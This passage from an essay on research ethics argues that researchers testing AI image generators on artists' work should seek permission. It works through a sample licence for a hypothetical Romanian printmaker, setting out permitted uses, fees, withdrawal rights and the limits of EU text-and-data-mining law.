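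Material gathered for research can also reach companies. LAION assembled its data as a non-profit, and companies built products with it. Researchers who prompt a commercial generator with images give those images directly to the company. An artist may be happy to help a professor but not OpenAI, and she can agree to one and refuse the other only if somebody asks her.

Small studies have little excuse for not asking permission, since the Bucharest researchers needed to contact only twelve people. Asking can also reveal a harm that the researchers hadn't considered. Two of the artists who refused Porquet and colleagues felt that watching a machine reproduce their life's work would be too confronting, a concern that no copyright rule would have revealed.

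Researchers who want permission to use a work may first have to decide whom to ask. An illustrator may have sold the rights to a picture, and a song may belong to several people. Hutiri and colleagues point out that some folk songs and struggle songs have no identifiable author, and that the communities that cherish them may look after them collectively and not regard them as any individual's property.

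The case for asking artists first outweighs the case against it when a study sets out to imitate a named, living artist, but not when it measures thousands of works together. The literary study is harder to judge because it named the writers it used but needed an unbiased sample. Its researchers could have written to each writer, offered to leave them out, and reported how many declined, as surveys report response rates, so that readers could judge the bias. Writers who learned of the plan could also have asked what would happen to the model afterwards.

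### A licence for one artist

Suppose Irina, a printmaker in Iași, makes linocuts of housing estates. A university wants two generators to imitate three of her prints, and wants her to grade the results. One is a book cover whose rights she sold to the publisher, so she replaces it with a print she owns outright.

The agreement should list each use separately, as some musicians' contracts already do. A Munich court judgment (LG München I, 2026) quotes an agreement in which composers transferred rights over the use of their music in AI systems to their collecting society. That agreement lists training, fine-tuning, the processing of context information and output. "Context information" appears to include examples that someone supplies with a prompt, which "training" alone might not cover.

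| Use | Irina's answer | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring her prints by computer | Yes | The university stores the files securely and deletes them after five years |
| Uploading them as examples | Yes | Two named generators, on accounts that exclude training |
| Fine-tuning a model on them | No | The researchers may ask again for a separate study |
| Training by the AI companies | No | The researchers check the account settings and keep a record of them |
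| Printing her works and the pastiches in a paper | Yes | Small images, with captions stating that the pastiches are not hers |
| Posting the images as an open dataset | No | Other researchers may see them on request, under the same terms |
| Trying a third generator | Not yet | The researchers ask first, and silence counts as no |

Under Article 3, a contract can't stop a European university from mining works to which it has lawful access, so a refusal in the first row might not bind the university. Irina has more secure control over uses that go beyond mining, particularly publication and the open dataset. The last row covers what happened when the Bucharest study moved from ChatGPT to Gemini.

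Each generator makes two pictures from each print, so Irina has 12 to grade. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid expert readers $100 for ten comparisons of style, and at that rate Irina would earn $120. The university should add a fee for borrowing her prints, because it would need them even if someone else graded the pictures. If it can't afford the fee, it should tell her at the start.

The artist chooses whether the paper names her. Being named gives her credit, but people who search for her work may then find the machine imitations too. She sees the pictures before publication and can add a short reply. She has no say over the findings or how the researchers use her grades, because a study that its subject can edit is of little use to anyone else.

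The artist can withdraw at any time before the researchers submit the paper. If she does, they delete her files and the pastiches. If she withdraws after publication, they stop any new use, but the paper remains published. The researchers also run each print in a fresh session with memory off. If a pastiche still includes another contributor's work, as ChatGPT's picture after Patkowitsch did, they show it to both artists and publish it only if both agree.

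The agreement binds the university but not a stranger who downloads the same three prints from Irina's website. If an AI company kept her images in breach of its own terms, the university could complain, but it could not remove them from a finished model. The researchers should tell her this before she signs.
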